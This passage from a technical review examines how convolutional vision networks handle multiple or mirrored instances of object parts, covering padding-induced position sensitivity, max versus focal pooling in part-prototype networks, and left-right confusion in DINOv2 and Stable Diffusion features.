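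Researchers measured the difference between texture and shape detectors by optimizing an image twice as large as the receptive field so that every crop would activate the unit as strongly as possible. For texture detectors, the crops worked almost as well as images made for a single position. For shape detectors, the response dropped substantially because no image can have the right shape in the right place in every crop. In VGG-19, units in higher layers tended to tolerate shifts less than units in lower ones. ResNet-50 had far fewer units that tolerated any placement, so the proportion of each kind depends on the architecture.

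A shape detector can still respond to every instance of a shape in an image. For example, a filter that detects a circle in the lower half of its receptive field peaks slightly above the centre of each circle as it slides across the image. A texture detector instead responds strongly over a broad area. However, Cadena and colleagues examined only early and middle layers, where units respond to grids and curves rather than ears and wheels.

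Their results also show that a common way to visualize units, synthesizing an image that activates the whole feature map, can hide what a unit detects. One unit needed a circular pattern at the top right with rays pointing to the bottom left, but the image for its whole map looked like a field of slanted edges. A researcher who saw only that image could mistake a shape detector for a texture detector.

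### How the border reveals position

A unit may also respond to a part in one region of the image and miss an identical copy elsewhere, even though weight sharing applies the same filter at every position. Weight sharing doesn't determine the filter's input at the border, where the filter extends beyond the image. Most networks fill the missing positions with zeros. This zero padding keeps the feature map from shrinking at every layer.

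Zeros added around an image can reveal where its border is. If a row of five equally bright pixels, 1 1 1 1 1, has a zero added at each end, the filter (-1, 0, 1) followed by a ReLU gives 1 0 0 0 0. The row itself contains no edge, so the 1 marks the left border of the image. A wheel-detecting unit in the next layer could have a negative weight for this signal and so respond less to wheels near that border. Later layers can pass the signal further inward.

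The border can also remove a response altogether. The filter (1, 0, 0) copies each value one place to the right. It turns the row 1 0 0 0 1, which has two identical bright pixels, into 0 1 0 0 0. The copy of the second pixel would fall outside the map, so the output contains only one of the two instances. Ten such layers in sequence would erase everything within ten positions of the right border.

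Kayhan and van Gemert showed that networks can use such effects. They placed the same image patch at the top left or bottom right of a picture and trained a network to tell the two cases apart. The network had one convolutional layer with a single 5×5 filter, and it kept only the highest value of the filter's map. It classified the location perfectly, whereas a network that responded identically at every position would have been right half of the time.

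They then tested how far from the border position information reaches. They shrank 3,000 ImageNet photographs to 56 by 56 pixels, placed each in a corner of a black square 112 pixels wide, and added black borders of up to 512 pixels. ResNet-18 could still classify the photograph's location with a border of 128 pixels. In an ordinary ImageNet input of 224 by 224 pixels, no pixel is more than 112 from the border, so position can affect responses anywhere in the image. Filters trained on ImageNet carried the information further inward than random filters did, even though the training task was to name objects.

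### A network that relies on place

In another experiment, Kayhan and van Gemert tested whether a network would use position when its task didn't require it. The images showed a red block and a green block on a black background, and the network had to identify which was on the left. In training, pairs with red on the left were always near the top, and pairs with green on the left were near the bottom. One test set kept this arrangement, and the other swapped top and bottom.

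| Treatment of the border | Same arrangement | Reversed arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| No padding | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| Zero padding | 99.8% | 8.4% |
| Circular padding, which wraps the image around | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| Full convolution | 89.7% | 89.7% |

Full convolution adds enough zeros around the image for every weight of a filter to be applied to every pixel. With ordinary zero padding, the network was right in only 8.4 per cent of the reversed cases, far below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so it had mostly learned position rather than the order of the colours. This is an extreme case, because position predicted the answer perfectly in training. The correlation is weaker in photographs, where wheels tend to be low and skies high.

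Position sensitivity also reduced accuracy on real images. On ImageNet photographs shifted by up to 64 pixels, full convolution raised the accuracy of ResNet-34 from 82.06 to 85.66 per cent. The much deeper ResNet-101 gained less than one percentage point.

### Reading position from a trained classifier

In *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020) froze VGG-16 and ResNet-152 classifiers trained on ImageNet and added one small convolutional layer without padding. They trained this layer to turn the network's feature maps into a fixed pattern, such as a ramp from dark on one side to bright on the other. The pattern was the same for every image, so the layer could not predict it from the image's content.

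The table gives the rank correlation between the predicted and the true pattern on natural photographs, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relation.

| Input to the added layer | Horizontal ramp | Bright spot in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels of the image | 0.012 | -0.001 |
| VGG-16 | 0.742 | 0.814 |
| VGG-16 with its padding removed | 0.381 | 0.359 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.933 | 0.936 |

The correlation for the ramp rose from 0.101 with only the first block of VGG-16 to 0.657 with only the fifth. The deeper maps, where part detectors are most likely to be, therefore contain more information about position. On black images, ResNet-152 reached a correlation of 0.987.

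Removing the padding roughly halved the correlation, which supports padding as a main source of the position information. However, the team removed the padding from a network trained with it, which disturbs the features in general and may explain some of the drop. The experiment also measures the information in many units together, so it doesn't show that any single part detector is sensitive to position.

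The follow-up *Position, Padding and Predictions* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021) concludes that a lack of padding precludes position encoding. This seems to contradict the test with coloured blocks, where the network without padding relied on position most. The two results probably concern different things. Without padding, each response depends only on the pixels beneath it, so identical patches get identical responses. But some filter weights never reach pixels near the border, so filters can miss objects there, and a network that keeps only the highest response can use those misses to distinguish positions.

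### The same traffic light, seen and missed

The clearest practical example is a traffic-light detector that found a small light in one frame but missed it in the next, after the car had moved slightly. In *Mind the Pad*, Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) fed the network a blank image and found that padding had produced bright and dark lines in its feature maps. These lines grew inward from the border with each layer and raised the "background" score in a band near the top.

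A clearly visible light in this band got a detection score of only 7 per cent. When the team shifted the image up or down so that the light left the band, the score became high. They also moved a single light across the image, and the detector failed exactly in the band. With padding that mirrors the values at the border, it could detect lights in the band too. The original detector could therefore find one of two identical lights in a street and miss the other purely because of their positions.

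Two filters in the detector also had very different average maps. One responded mainly in the top half of the image and the other mainly on the street. Road scenes contain different things at the top and bottom, so this alone doesn't show a bias. The blank image is better evidence because it has no content that could explain the differences.

Padding can also make a network process left and right differently. When ResNets process images of 224 by 224 pixels, the layers that shrink the feature map use the padded zeros only at the top and left, and the filters near these layers are visibly lopsided when averaged. Retraining with images one pixel larger greatly reduced this asymmetry and raised the accuracy of ResNet-50 from 75.65 to 76.01 per cent. Anyone who compares a ResNet unit's responses to left and right ears should rule out this effect first.

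### Units that detect the border

In *Padding Aware Neurons*, Garcia-Gasulla, Gimenez-Abalos and Martin-Torres (2023) searched for single filters whose responses at the border clearly differ from those elsewhere. Such filters made up about 2 per cent of filters and appeared in all three networks they examined. GoogLeNet, which has the same architecture as InceptionV1, had 58 of them. In the examples they show, replacing the zero padding with mirrored image values stopped the filters from distinguishing the border from the centre.

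To see what border detectors do, the team changed the padding of only the 81 it had found in ResNet-50. The total probability the network gave "cheetah" across all test images rose by about 10 per cent, and the total for "drum" fell by about 9 per cent. But the predicted class changed for only 67 of the 5,000 images whose outputs changed most, so border detectors influence the network's confidence much more often than its final answer.

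Position information can also survive pooling. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, trained a network to identify which of 49 grid cells contained a small picture. The network averaged each feature map to a single number, but it was still always right because different units responded to different places. When the team shuffled the order of the units, accuracy fell to 21.4 per cent. The network also reached 100 per cent with two kinds of padding that reuse image values, so replacing zero padding doesn't necessarily remove position information. These networks were trained to identify location, so they show what units can encode rather than how a wheel unit usually behaves.

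*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (2024) finds that zero padding also helps networks that generate images distinguish corners, edges and the interior, but does not give them exact coordinates. *Translation-Equivariance of Normalization Layers and Aliasing in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) notes that ordinary layers also cause unequal responses through aliasing, the same dependence on a coarse grid seen with pooling. *Per-channel autoregressive linear prediction padding in tiled CNN processing* (2025) tested networks that sharpen images, using padding that extrapolates from nearby values. The networks learned to compensate for border errors to roughly the same degree with every padding method, including zeros.

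A unit that responds to only one of two dog heads may therefore be selective for the direction the dog faces or for its position in the image. Swapping the two dogs without mirroring them would help distinguish these explanations. If the unit still responds to the same dog, it is probably selective for direction or some other aspect of appearance. If the response stays on the same side of the image, position is the better explanation.

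## Part-prototype networks, where only the strongest match counts

Even if a unit responds to both wheels of a car, the second response may not affect the classification. Researchers have to intervene on the unit to check this in an ordinary convolutional network. In a part-prototype network, they can tell from the design, because a fixed rule reduces each map of responses to a single number before classification.

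### How ProtoPNet classifies a bird

*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet, the model on which most later part-prototype networks build. The paper's main test was distinguishing 200 bird species. An ordinary convolutional network first turns a photograph into a 7 by 7 grid of feature vectors. ProtoPNet then compares these with prototypes, which are learned vectors of the same length, ten for each species. During training, it replaces each prototype with the most similar feature vector from a training photograph of that species, so a researcher can look up the patch it came from, such as a woodpecker's head.

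To classify a new photograph, the network takes four steps:

1. Measure the distance between a prototype and the feature vector at each of the 49 positions.
2. Convert the distances into similarities, which form a map.
3. Keep only the highest similarity in the map as the prototype's score.
4. Multiply the scores of all prototypes by a weight for each species, add them up and choose the species with the highest total.

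For a prototype p, the score is

$$g_p = \max_{z} \log\left(\frac{\|z-p\|^2+1}{\|z-p\|^2+\epsilon}\right)$$

where z runs over the feature vectors and ε is a small constant that keeps the result finite. Ignoring ε, a squared distance of 1 gives a similarity of 0.69, and a squared distance of 0.01 gives 4.62. In one photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, a head prototype of that species scored 6.499 and a wing prototype 4.392. The weights start at 1 for a prototype's own species and -0.5 for the others, and later training moves the negative ones towards zero.

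A prototype counts as a unit here because its map gives a response at every position. The map can peak on both wings of a bird, but step 3 keeps only the higher peak. Chen and colleagues describe the score as how strongly a part is present in "some" patch of the image.

The lower peak still serves as a backup. If the two wings have similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 and a branch hides the better match, the score falls only to 0.8. But while both wings are visible, the weaker match adds nothing to the score.

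One wing can still count several times. For a photograph of a Florida jay, the three most similar prototypes were all wing prototypes of that species. If all three match the same wing most strongly, the total counts that wing three times and omits the other. Different prototypes could in principle specialise in different wings, so that the total included both.

Training also concentrates on the best match. One term of the loss pulls the closest position in each photograph towards the closest prototype of the correct species. Once one wing matches well, this term does nothing to improve the match on the other wing.

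These restrictions reduced accuracy on birds only slightly, if at all. Across six underlying networks, ProtoPNet was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary version, and more accurate with both VGG networks. However, bird species don't differ in how many wings they have, so counting wings would do little to help a network tell them apart.

### The same two peaks under different pooling rules

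Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment*, changed the rule for reducing the map. Their network, ProtoPool, lets classes share prototypes. One prototype for a convex tailgate served nine models of car, for example. It also replaces the maximum with a focal similarity, which Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, write as

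$$g = \max(a) - \operatorname{mean}(a)$$

where a is the prototype's similarity map. A prototype gets a high score if it matches one small area well and the rest of the image poorly.

A 7 by 7 map might have a similarity of 0.1 everywhere except at one wheel, where it is 0.9. The 49 values add up to 5.7, so their average is 0.116 and the focal score is 0.784. If a second wheel has a similarity of 0.8, the average rises to 0.131 and the focal score falls to 0.769. The last row of the table shows a texture that matches at 24 positions.

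| Similarity map | Maximum | Average | Sum | Focal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wheel at 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.116 | 5.7 | 0.784 |
| Two wheels at 0.9 and 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.131 | 6.4 | 0.769 |
| Texture at 0.9 in 24 positions | 0.9 | 0.492 | 24.1 | 0.408 |

A prototype's response to a second wheel leaves the maximum unchanged, raises the average and the sum, and lowers the focal score. The prototype and its map are the same in every case. The effect on the score therefore depends on the pooling rule and does not show whether the prototype detects wheels.

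A second wheel lowers the focal similarity score by only 0.7/49, or about 0.014, while the texture loses almost half of its score. Focal similarity therefore penalizes pairs of parts much less than the loss that trains a filter to fire only once does.

Rymarczyk and colleagues introduced focal similarity because they were concerned that a prototype could score highly by matching the whole image, which lets it settle on background. They also objected that, under the maximum, only the strongest position receives a training signal. They didn't design focal similarity to suppress second instances. However, a small increase at the strongest of 49 positions raises the score by 48/49 of that increase, and the same increase anywhere else lowers it by 1/49. When a higher score would help the classification, training therefore strengthens the best match and slightly weakens every other position equally,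 whether it shows a second wheel or a patch of road.

Focal similarity made almost no difference to accuracy, which was 85.5 per cent with it and 85.3 per cent without it on birds, and 88.9 and 88.8 per cent on cars. But when forty online workers rated how salient the highlighted feature was on a scale from 1 to 5, the mean rating was 3.66 with focal similarity and 2.85 without. A tightly highlighted wheel looks more salient than a diffuse area, but the ratings don't show whether the prototype finds wheels in other photographs.

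PIP-Net (Nauta, van Keulen and Seifert, 2023) uses another kind of competition. A softmax makes the prototypes compete at each position, so that ideally only one is active there (*Personalized Interpretability*, 2025). Positions don't compete with each other, so the same prototype can be fully active on both wheels. PIP-Net then takes each prototype's maximum over positions, so the second wheel adds nothing to the prototype's score.

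### Does a prototype always mark the same part?

A prototype's name usually comes from a few highlighted patches, which is also how early claims about wheel filters arose. Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, tested the names against labelled points for 15 kinds of bird part. For each test photograph of a prototype's own species, they drew a box of 72 by 72 pixels around its strongest match and noted which labelled parts lay inside. They then computed two scores:

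- The consistency score is the percentage of prototypes for which some part lies inside the box in at least 80 per cent of the photographs.
- The stability score is the percentage of cases in which the box contains exactly the same parts after the researchers add random noise to the photograph, averaged over prototypes.

The table gives the lowest and highest values across five underlying networks.

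| Model | Consistency | Stability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 15.1–31.6 | 53.8–60.4 | 78.0–80.2% |
| ProtoPool | 32.4–48.5 | 55.3–62.7 | 78.4–82.0% |
| Huang and colleagues' own model | 56.5–72.0 | 63.5–72.1 | 82.5–86.5% |

In ProtoPNet, more than two thirds of the prototypes failed to mark any one part reliably, even within a single species and with a fairly large box. One inconsistent prototype switched between the wing, the belly and the feet. This is a serious problem for reading prototypes as part detectors. ProtoPool did better, but it differs from ProtoPNet in several ways, so the improvement may not be due to focal similarity.

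Like location instability, both scores ignore everything except the strongest match, including a response to the other wing. A prototype that finds every wing can therefore score badly. Suppose its peaks are 0.90 on the left wing and 0.80 on the right, and noise changes them to 0.84 and 0.86. The box moves to the right wing and may now contain different parts, which counts as unstable, although the prototype still responds to both wings and its highest peak has barely changed. A prototype whose strongest match is the left leg in half of the photographs and the right leg in the other half fails the 80 per cent test if the labels distinguish the legs, unless another part is regularly in the box. It passes if the labels treat both legs as one part. Some of the measured inconsistency may therefore come from paired parts, though this can't explain a prototype that switches from wing to belly.

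Huang and colleagues identified another cause, which is that training penalizes a prototype for matching other classes. A ProtoPNet prototype for the wing of a chipping sparrow must not match a field sparrow, although the two wings look almost the same, so training pushes the prototype away from the part it would otherwise represent. To reduce this pressure, the researchers let each prototype contribute only to the score of its own species. With a ResNet-34, this change alone raised consistency from 52.9 to 67.5. With a DenseNet-121, the average number of close counterparts a prototype had in other species rose from 6.2 to 11.8. Without the penalty, the network seems to learn similar wing prototypes for many birds, though still as separate vectors rather than one general wing detector.

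PIP-Net can also learn mixed prototypes. *Personalized Interpretability* shows one that combines throats and heads of different colours. If such a prototype had two peaks on one bird, they could be a throat and a head rather than two instances of the same part.

### Prototypes that count

Some recent models use every match because their task requires it. Mohammed, Tavanapong and colleagues (2025), in *CountXplain*, built a prototype network that counts cells in microscope images. It computes similarity maps as ProtoPNet does, with three or four prototypes for cells and the same number for background. It then adds up the maps instead of taking their maxima:

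$$\text{count} = \sum_{h,w} \sum_i \theta_i\, S_i(h,w)$$

Here S_i(h,w) is the similarity of prototype i at position (h,w), and θ_i is its learned weight. Every additional cell can now raise the total. If the two maps with wheels showed cells instead, and a background prototype cancelled the 0.1 at every position, the totals would be 0.8 for one cell and 1.5 for two. Training adjusts the weights and prototypes to bring the total close to the true count.

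The count was off by an average of 2.59 cells on one public dataset, where images average 34 cells, and 3.42 on another, where they average 141. CSRNet, the counting network that supplied the features, had errors of 2.61 and 3.49 without prototypes. So a few prototypes, each compared with every position, can support accurate counts of many instances.

However, a model can get the total right without finding every cell, because a missed cell and a false alarm can cancel out. Prototypes can also cancel one another if some have negative weights. *Proto4DME* (Mohammed and Tavanapong, 2026) prevents the second kind of cancellation by allowing only non-negative contributions, so a stronger response can never lower the count.

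CountXplain also checked individual regions. It marked the top 1 per cent of values in a similarity map, drew a box around each connected region and asked three experts in cell counting what the boxes contained. For cell prototypes, agreement averaged about 97 per cent over the sampled images. This suggests that the prototypes respond to cells, but it doesn't show how many cells they miss. Cells are also an easier case than wheels or ears, since many look alike and none has a fixed place in a larger object.

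*Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* (2025) compares pooling rules on ordinary photographs. A detector cuts up to seven objects out of each photograph, and a second model describes each crop with concepts such as "pelican". The system then combines the descriptions by taking, for each concept, the maximum, the sum or the number of crops in which it is active, among other rules, and a linear classifier makes the prediction. No rule was best on every dataset, but the maximum did slightly better when the task depended only on whether something was present, and the sum did slightly better when the task depended on how many there were.

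The sum can distinguish one pelican from two, but only because the detector has already separated the birds. The concept "pelican" doesn't have to respond at two places in one feature map, so the result is little evidence of whether a single unit could find both. On a test with categories such as "pair of pets", accuracy fell when the system used more than three objects, probably because some of the extra crops were wrong or repeated an object.

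## Left and right parts in the features of large vision models

A part-prototype network compares one learned vector with every patch of an image. Researchers can run a similar comparison on a large pretrained model. They take the feature vector at one point in a photograph, such as a cat's left front paw, and look for the most similar vector in a photograph of another cat. This task is called semantic correspondence. The correct match is the other cat's left front paw, but the most similar vector is often at the right front paw instead.

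### Matching points by comparing vectors

If x is the vector at the chosen point and y_j is the vector at position j in the second image, the predicted match is the position with the highest cosine similarity:

$$\hat{j} = \arg\max_j \frac{x \cdot y_j}{\|x\|\,\|y_j\|}$$

The similarities at all positions form a map, much like the feature map of a unit whose weights are x. A map that is high on all four paws is a multi-instance response. But the task uses only the highest peak, as ProtoPNet does, so a correct match does not show how similar the other paws were. If the match is wrong, the wrong paw was more similar than the correct one.

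Most of this work uses DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on images without labels, and Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text. Researchers run Stable Diffusion on a photograph and use its intermediate activations as features. Neither model was trained to match points, but simple comparisons of their features beat many systems built for the task.

The usual score is the percentage of correct keypoints, where a keypoint is a labelled point such as a paw or the tip of an ear. A match counts as correct if it falls within a certain distance of the labelled point, set at a tenth of the longer side of the box around the object.

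### Which matches are ambiguous

Zhang, Herrmann and colleagues (2023), in *Telling Left from Right*, measured how much of the error comes from confusing instances of the same part. (This is a different team from Zhang, Wu and Zhu.) They grouped the keypoints of each type of object by part, so a cat's two ears form one group and its four paws another. They called a match "geometry-aware" if the second image shows at least one other keypoint from the same group. For example, matching a cat's left ear is geometry-aware if both ears are visible in the second image, but not if only the left ear is.

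The groups don't include eyes or nostrils, which are so close together that the score can't reliably distinguish left from right. The test therefore doesn't cover the 2018 claim that two eyes need two filters.

Ambiguous matches made up 59.6 per cent of the keypoint pairs in SPair-71k, a standard test with 18 types of object, and 82.4 per cent of its image pairs contained at least one ambiguous match. The share was close to 100 per cent for bottles, potted plants and televisions, which people usually photograph from similar angles. In a second test, which Zhang and colleagues built from AP-10K's animal photographs, 45.7 per cent of the keypoint pairs were ambiguous.

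The table gives the percentage of correct keypoints. The AP-10K columns cover pairs of animals of the same species.

| Features | SPair-71k, all | SPair-71k, ambiguous | AP-10K, all | AP-10K, ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 53.9 | 42.0 | 60.9 | 48.6 |
| Stable Diffusion | 52.9 | 42.5 | 50.3 | 34.6 |
| Both combined | 59.9 | 49.3 | 62.9 | 49.5 |
| Combined, with Zhang and colleagues' untrained remedy | 65.4 | 56.8 | 68.7 | 57.8 |
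| Combined, with an earlier trained adapter | 74.6 | 67.6 | 77.0 | 69.3 |
| Combined, with Zhang and colleagues' trained adapter | 82.9 | 77.4 | 87.5 | 82.8 |

For the untrained features, accuracy on ambiguous matches in SPair-71k was 10 to 12 points lower than on all matches. The gap between ambiguous and ordinary matches is larger, because the score for all matches includes the ambiguous ones. Weighting the scores by the number of keypoints suggests that the combined features got about 75 per cent of ordinary matches right, compared with 49 per cent of ambiguous ones. This estimate is rough because the published scores are averages over images.

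In every category, the difference in orientation between the two objects affected accuracy more on ambiguous matches than on all matches. For potted plants and televisions, whose pose hardly varies, the gap nearly disappeared. A model may therefore get some ambiguous matches right because two cats face the same way rather than because its features identify the left side of a cat.

### Recovering the side from the same features

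Zhang and colleagues' remedy, which needs no training, makes the two poses more alike. It flips the first image horizontally, compares both versions with the second image and keeps the version whose features match more closely overall. This raised the accuracy of the combined features on ambiguous matches from 49.3 to 55.0 per cent, and locating the peak in the similarity map more precisely raised it to 56.8 per cent. Using the method requires knowing which keypoints are mirror partners, because flipping an image turns a left paw into a right paw.

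The remedy can only work if the features contain information about the direction an animal faces. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 100 photographs of cats, which they labelled as facing left, right, front or back. They compared each photograph's features with those of generated cats in the four poses and chose the closest match. For cats facing sideways, Stable Diffusion's features distinguished left from right in 95.7 per cent of cases and the combined features in 98.6 per cent. DINOv2's features did so in only 63.8 per cent (44 of 69 cats, inferred from the percentages), although they distinguished front from back in every case.

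This comparison ignores where in the image each feature occurs. If the patches of a left-facing cat had the same vectors as the corresponding patches of its mirror image, the two poses would match equally well. Stable Diffusion's features therefore clearly change when a cat is mirrored. DINOv2's seem to change much less, or at least less consistently.

The second remedy is a small adapter network with 5 million parameters that transforms the combined features while the large models stay fixed. It was trained on labelled keypoint pairs, including pairs with mirrored images that had their left and right labels swapped. On SPair-71k, its accuracy on ambiguous matches was 77.4 per cent, compared with 67.6 per cent for the earlier adapter. When it was first trained on the animal photographs, it reached 82.3 per cent on ambiguous matches and 85.6 per cent on all matches. The share of matches on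 the wrong side fell from 9.4 per cent with the earlier adapter to 5.6 per cent.

These results show that the frozen features usually contain enough information to tell left from right, but that information may not be in each paw's own vector. The adapter consists of bottleneck layers, which normally include a small convolution, so it may infer a paw's side from neighbouring positions.

### Near misses and wrong sides

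An accuracy of 49 per cent on ambiguous matches is hard to interpret. If a model always found an ear but couldn't tell left from right, it would be right half the time. It would do better on small or distant animals, where the two ears are so close that either counts as correct.

Hartwig, Muhle and colleagues (2025) separated these cases in *GECO*. They used animal photographs in which both the correct keypoint and its mirror partner are visible, and counted how often a match landed near only the correct keypoint, near both, or near only the partner. The remaining matches landed near neither. The last column below, calculated from their figures, gives the share of correct matches among those near only one of the two keypoints.

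| Features | Correct side | Near both | Wrong side | Correct when clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2 | 17.0% | 38.8% | 16.0% | 52% |
| DINOv2 | 24.5% | 51.8% | 16.0% | 60% |
| ADM, another image generator | 25.2% | 43.8% | 8.4% | 75% |
| Zhang and colleagues' adapter | 36.2% | 53.1% | 2.9% | 93% |
| GECO | 40.0% | 53.2% | 2.3% | 95% |

The original DINO chose the correct side barely more often than chance. DINOv2 did somewhat better, and ADM, which like Stable Diffusion was trained to generate images, was right three times out of four. For most models, about half of the matches don't show whether the model can tell left from right, so much of the confusion between sides is missing from the standard score.

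GECO itself is a version of DINOv2 with small trainable additions to its attention layers. Hartwig and colleagues trained these with optimal transport, a method that assigns the patches of one image to those of another all at once. If C_ij is the similarity of patch i in the first image to patch j in the second, and P_ij is the amount of i assigned to j, the method looks for

$$\hat{P} = \arg\max_P \sum_{i,j} P_{ij} C_{ij} + \lambda H(P)$$

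The entropy term H(P) spreads the assignment out so that every patch receives a training signal. Further terms keep the total assigned to each patch close to an estimate of how much of the object is visible. Patches with no counterpart can be assigned to a "dustbin". If the first photograph shows a zebra's left eye and the second shows only its right eye, the left eye should be assigned to the dustbin. Training only on points visible in both images would ignore this pair and never teach the model to distinguish the two eyes. The standard score also ignores such pairs.

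Hartwig and colleagues also tested whole parts, using PASCAL-Part with separate labels for left and right. They computed a typical vector for each part and assigned every patch in the test images to the part with the nearest vector. For parts with a left and a right version, such as eyes, wings and legs, the mean IoU rose from 57.6 per cent with DINOv2 to 63.0 with GECO. Across all parts, it fell from 39.8 to 37.9. Learning to separate the sides seems to have made the features slightly worse at separating parts in general.

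GECO's success shows that a small change to DINOv2, about 1.4 megabytes of additions, is enough for its features to distinguish left parts from right parts. Because the additions change how DINOv2 computes its features, the original vectors may not have contained that information already.

### Learning the side from 3D reconstructions

Because labelled keypoints are expensive, Jesslen, Dünkel and Kortylewski (2026) used 3D reconstructions instead in *Geometry Matters*. Their system builds a 3D model of the object in each photograph and aligns it with the picture. About 6 per cent of the reconstructions, most often those of buses, boats and trains, were rotated by one or more quarter turns relative to other objects of the same type, so the team added a step to correct this.

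A second network then describes every point on the 3D surface by its shape and surroundings. It can distinguish a car's front wheel from its rear wheel, even if they look identical in the photograph. The system combines these descriptions with features from DINO models and Stable Diffusion to propose matches between two photographs. It keeps a match only if the image features and the 3D shapes point to nearly the same place on the surface. The system uses the remaining matches to train an adapter like the one in *Telling Left from Right*. At test time, the adapter receives only the image features.

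On SPair-71k, accuracy on ambiguous matches rose from 49.3 per cent for the untrained combination to 70.8, and accuracy on all matches rose from 59.9 to 73.0. The gap between the two shrank from 10.6 points to 2.2. Replacing DINOv2 with the newer DINOv3 accounts for only about one point of the overall gain. Checking the matches against the 3D shapes added 3.3 points in a version that used DINOv2.

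The improvement was uneven. Accuracy was 10.8 points higher for buses and 6.9 points higher for cars than with the best earlier method that used no human annotations, but 1.5 points lower for cats and 2.7 points lower for sheep. Jesslen and colleagues attribute the difference to the network that describes the 3D shapes, which learned mostly from rigid objects. The method therefore provides better evidence about vehicle parts, such as wheels, than about animal parts, such as ears and paws.

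With human labels, the gap can disappear. MARCO, a supervised model from 2026 that Jesslen and colleagues include for comparison, scored 87.5 per cent on ambiguous matches and 87.2 per cent on all matches. The confusion between left and right therefore occurs when pretrained features are compared in a simple way, and training can remove it.

### Labelling every pixel as left or right

In *Unsupervised Pixel-Level Semantic Left-Right Understanding of In-the-Wild Images*, Wang, Weißberg and Bernard (2026) tested more directly whether features distinguish an object's left side from its right. Without using left-right labels, they trained a small network to map frozen features from Stable Diffusion and DINOv3 to a value between -1 and 1 for each pixel, with one sign for the object's left side and the other for its right.

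The training signal comes from mirroring. The system extracts features from a photograph and from its mirror image, then flips the second set back so that both sets describe the same pixels. A cat's left ear looks like a right ear in the mirror image, so the two predictions for that pixel should have opposite signs. For photographs, the loss is

$$L_{img} = -\frac{1}{N}\,\|(S - \bar{S}) \cdot M\|$$

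where S and S̄ are the predictions from the original and the mirrored features, M selects the pixels of the object, and N is a scaling constant. Training makes the two sets of predictions as different as possible. If mirroring left the features unchanged, S and S̄ would always be equal, and no amount of training could reduce the loss. The method can only work if the frozen features differ between a part and its mirror image.

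A large difference could also come from some other property that changes under mirroring, so Wang and colleagues added rendered images of 3D models of people and four-legged animals. On these, they required neighbouring points to have similar values and half of the surface to fall on each side.

The network labelled 83.8 per cent of the keypoints in SPair-71k correctly. The method doesn't determine which sign means "left", so the researchers counted whichever choice gave the better result, which makes 50 per cent the lowest possible score. Accuracy was 91.3 per cent for cars, although none of the 3D models was a car, but only 68.1 per cent for bicycles, which are so thin that their left and right sides nearly coincide in many views.

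The score was also 83.8 per cent when all 18 types of object had to use the same sign for "left". A version that used only human 3D models still reached 78.2 per cent. The features therefore seem to represent side in a similar way for people, animals and vehicles, instead of having an unrelated code for each part.

In the same test, comparing the untrained features of Stable Diffusion and DINOv2 with templates gave only 51.9 per cent, almost no better than guessing. The test was poorly suited to finding information about side in these features, because the researchers averaged the features of each keypoint over the training images and sorted the averages into two clusters. The clusters follow whatever difference is largest, which could be between heads and feet rather than left and right. On rendered images, where each pixel could take the label of the most similar point on a 3D model, the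 same untrained features reached 83.7 per cent, compared with 87.4 for the trained network.

The trained network combined Stable Diffusion and DINOv3, so the result doesn't show how much information about left and right DINOv3 contains on its own. Stable Diffusion may have supplied most of it, as it did in the test with cats.

### How the features can confuse sides they distinguish

The wrong matches support the idea of a shared code for a part. If left and right paws had unrelated vectors, a model would match a paw to the opposite paw no more often than to any other part of the animal. But the success in recovering the side shows that the two paws don't have identical vectors.

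Both can be true if a vector contains a strong signal for the part and a weaker one for the side. Suppose the first number in a vector represents "paw", the second is 1 for left and -1 for right, and the third represents lighting. The chosen point is on a left paw in sunlight. The second photograph shows the other cat's left paw in shade and its right paw in sunlight.

| Paw | Vector | Similarity to the chosen point |
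|---|---|---|
| Chosen point: left, in sunlight | (3, 1, 2) | 1.00 |
| Second cat: left, in shade | (3, 1, -2) | 0.43 |
| Second cat: right, in sunlight | (3, -1, 2) | 0.86 |

The comparison picks the right paw because the lighting outweighs the side. A classifier that uses only the second number would identify the side correctly every time. An adapter can have the same effect by increasing the weight of the side relative to the lighting.

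This simple picture fits most of the results, including how easily small adapters correct the errors. But some of the information about side may describe the view rather than the animal. A cat's left paw tends to appear in a different place, and next to different things, depending on which way the cat faces. Attention can also carry information from the head to the paw, so the paw's vector may record which way the whole cat faces. For bottles, which have no left or right side of their own, Wang and colleagues' network divides the visible surface into two halves.

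### The likely role of mirrored training images

Hartwig and colleagues suggest that models such as DINOv2 confuse left and right because of how they are trained. These models learn to give similar representations to two altered versions of the same picture, which may, for example, be cropped, recoloured or flipped horizontally.

If f gives the features of a part, the argument has three steps:

1. Training on flipped pictures pushes f(left ear) towards f(mirrored left ear).
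2. A mirrored left ear looks like a right ear, so f(mirrored left ear) is close to f(right ear).
3. Therefore f(left ear) moves towards f(right ear).

Distinguishing left parts from right parts does not help a network meet this objective and may even hinder it. How strongly the objective affects the features of a single patch also depends on whether training compares patches or only summaries of whole images.

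The comparison with Stable Diffusion gives this explanation some support. Stable Diffusion was trained to generate images, not to give two versions of a picture similar representations, and it was much better than DINOv2 at telling which way a cat faces. In Hartwig and colleagues' test, the image generator ADM also put fewer matches on the wrong side than DINOv2 did. However, both generators differ from DINOv2 in architecture, training data and objective, so flipping may not be the cause. Stable Diffusion also makes many left-right errors, which suggests that flipping isn't the only cause of such errors.

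Left and right paws look alike, and photographs show animals facing both ways, so a network could learn similar features for the two sides from ordinary photographs, without artificial flipping.

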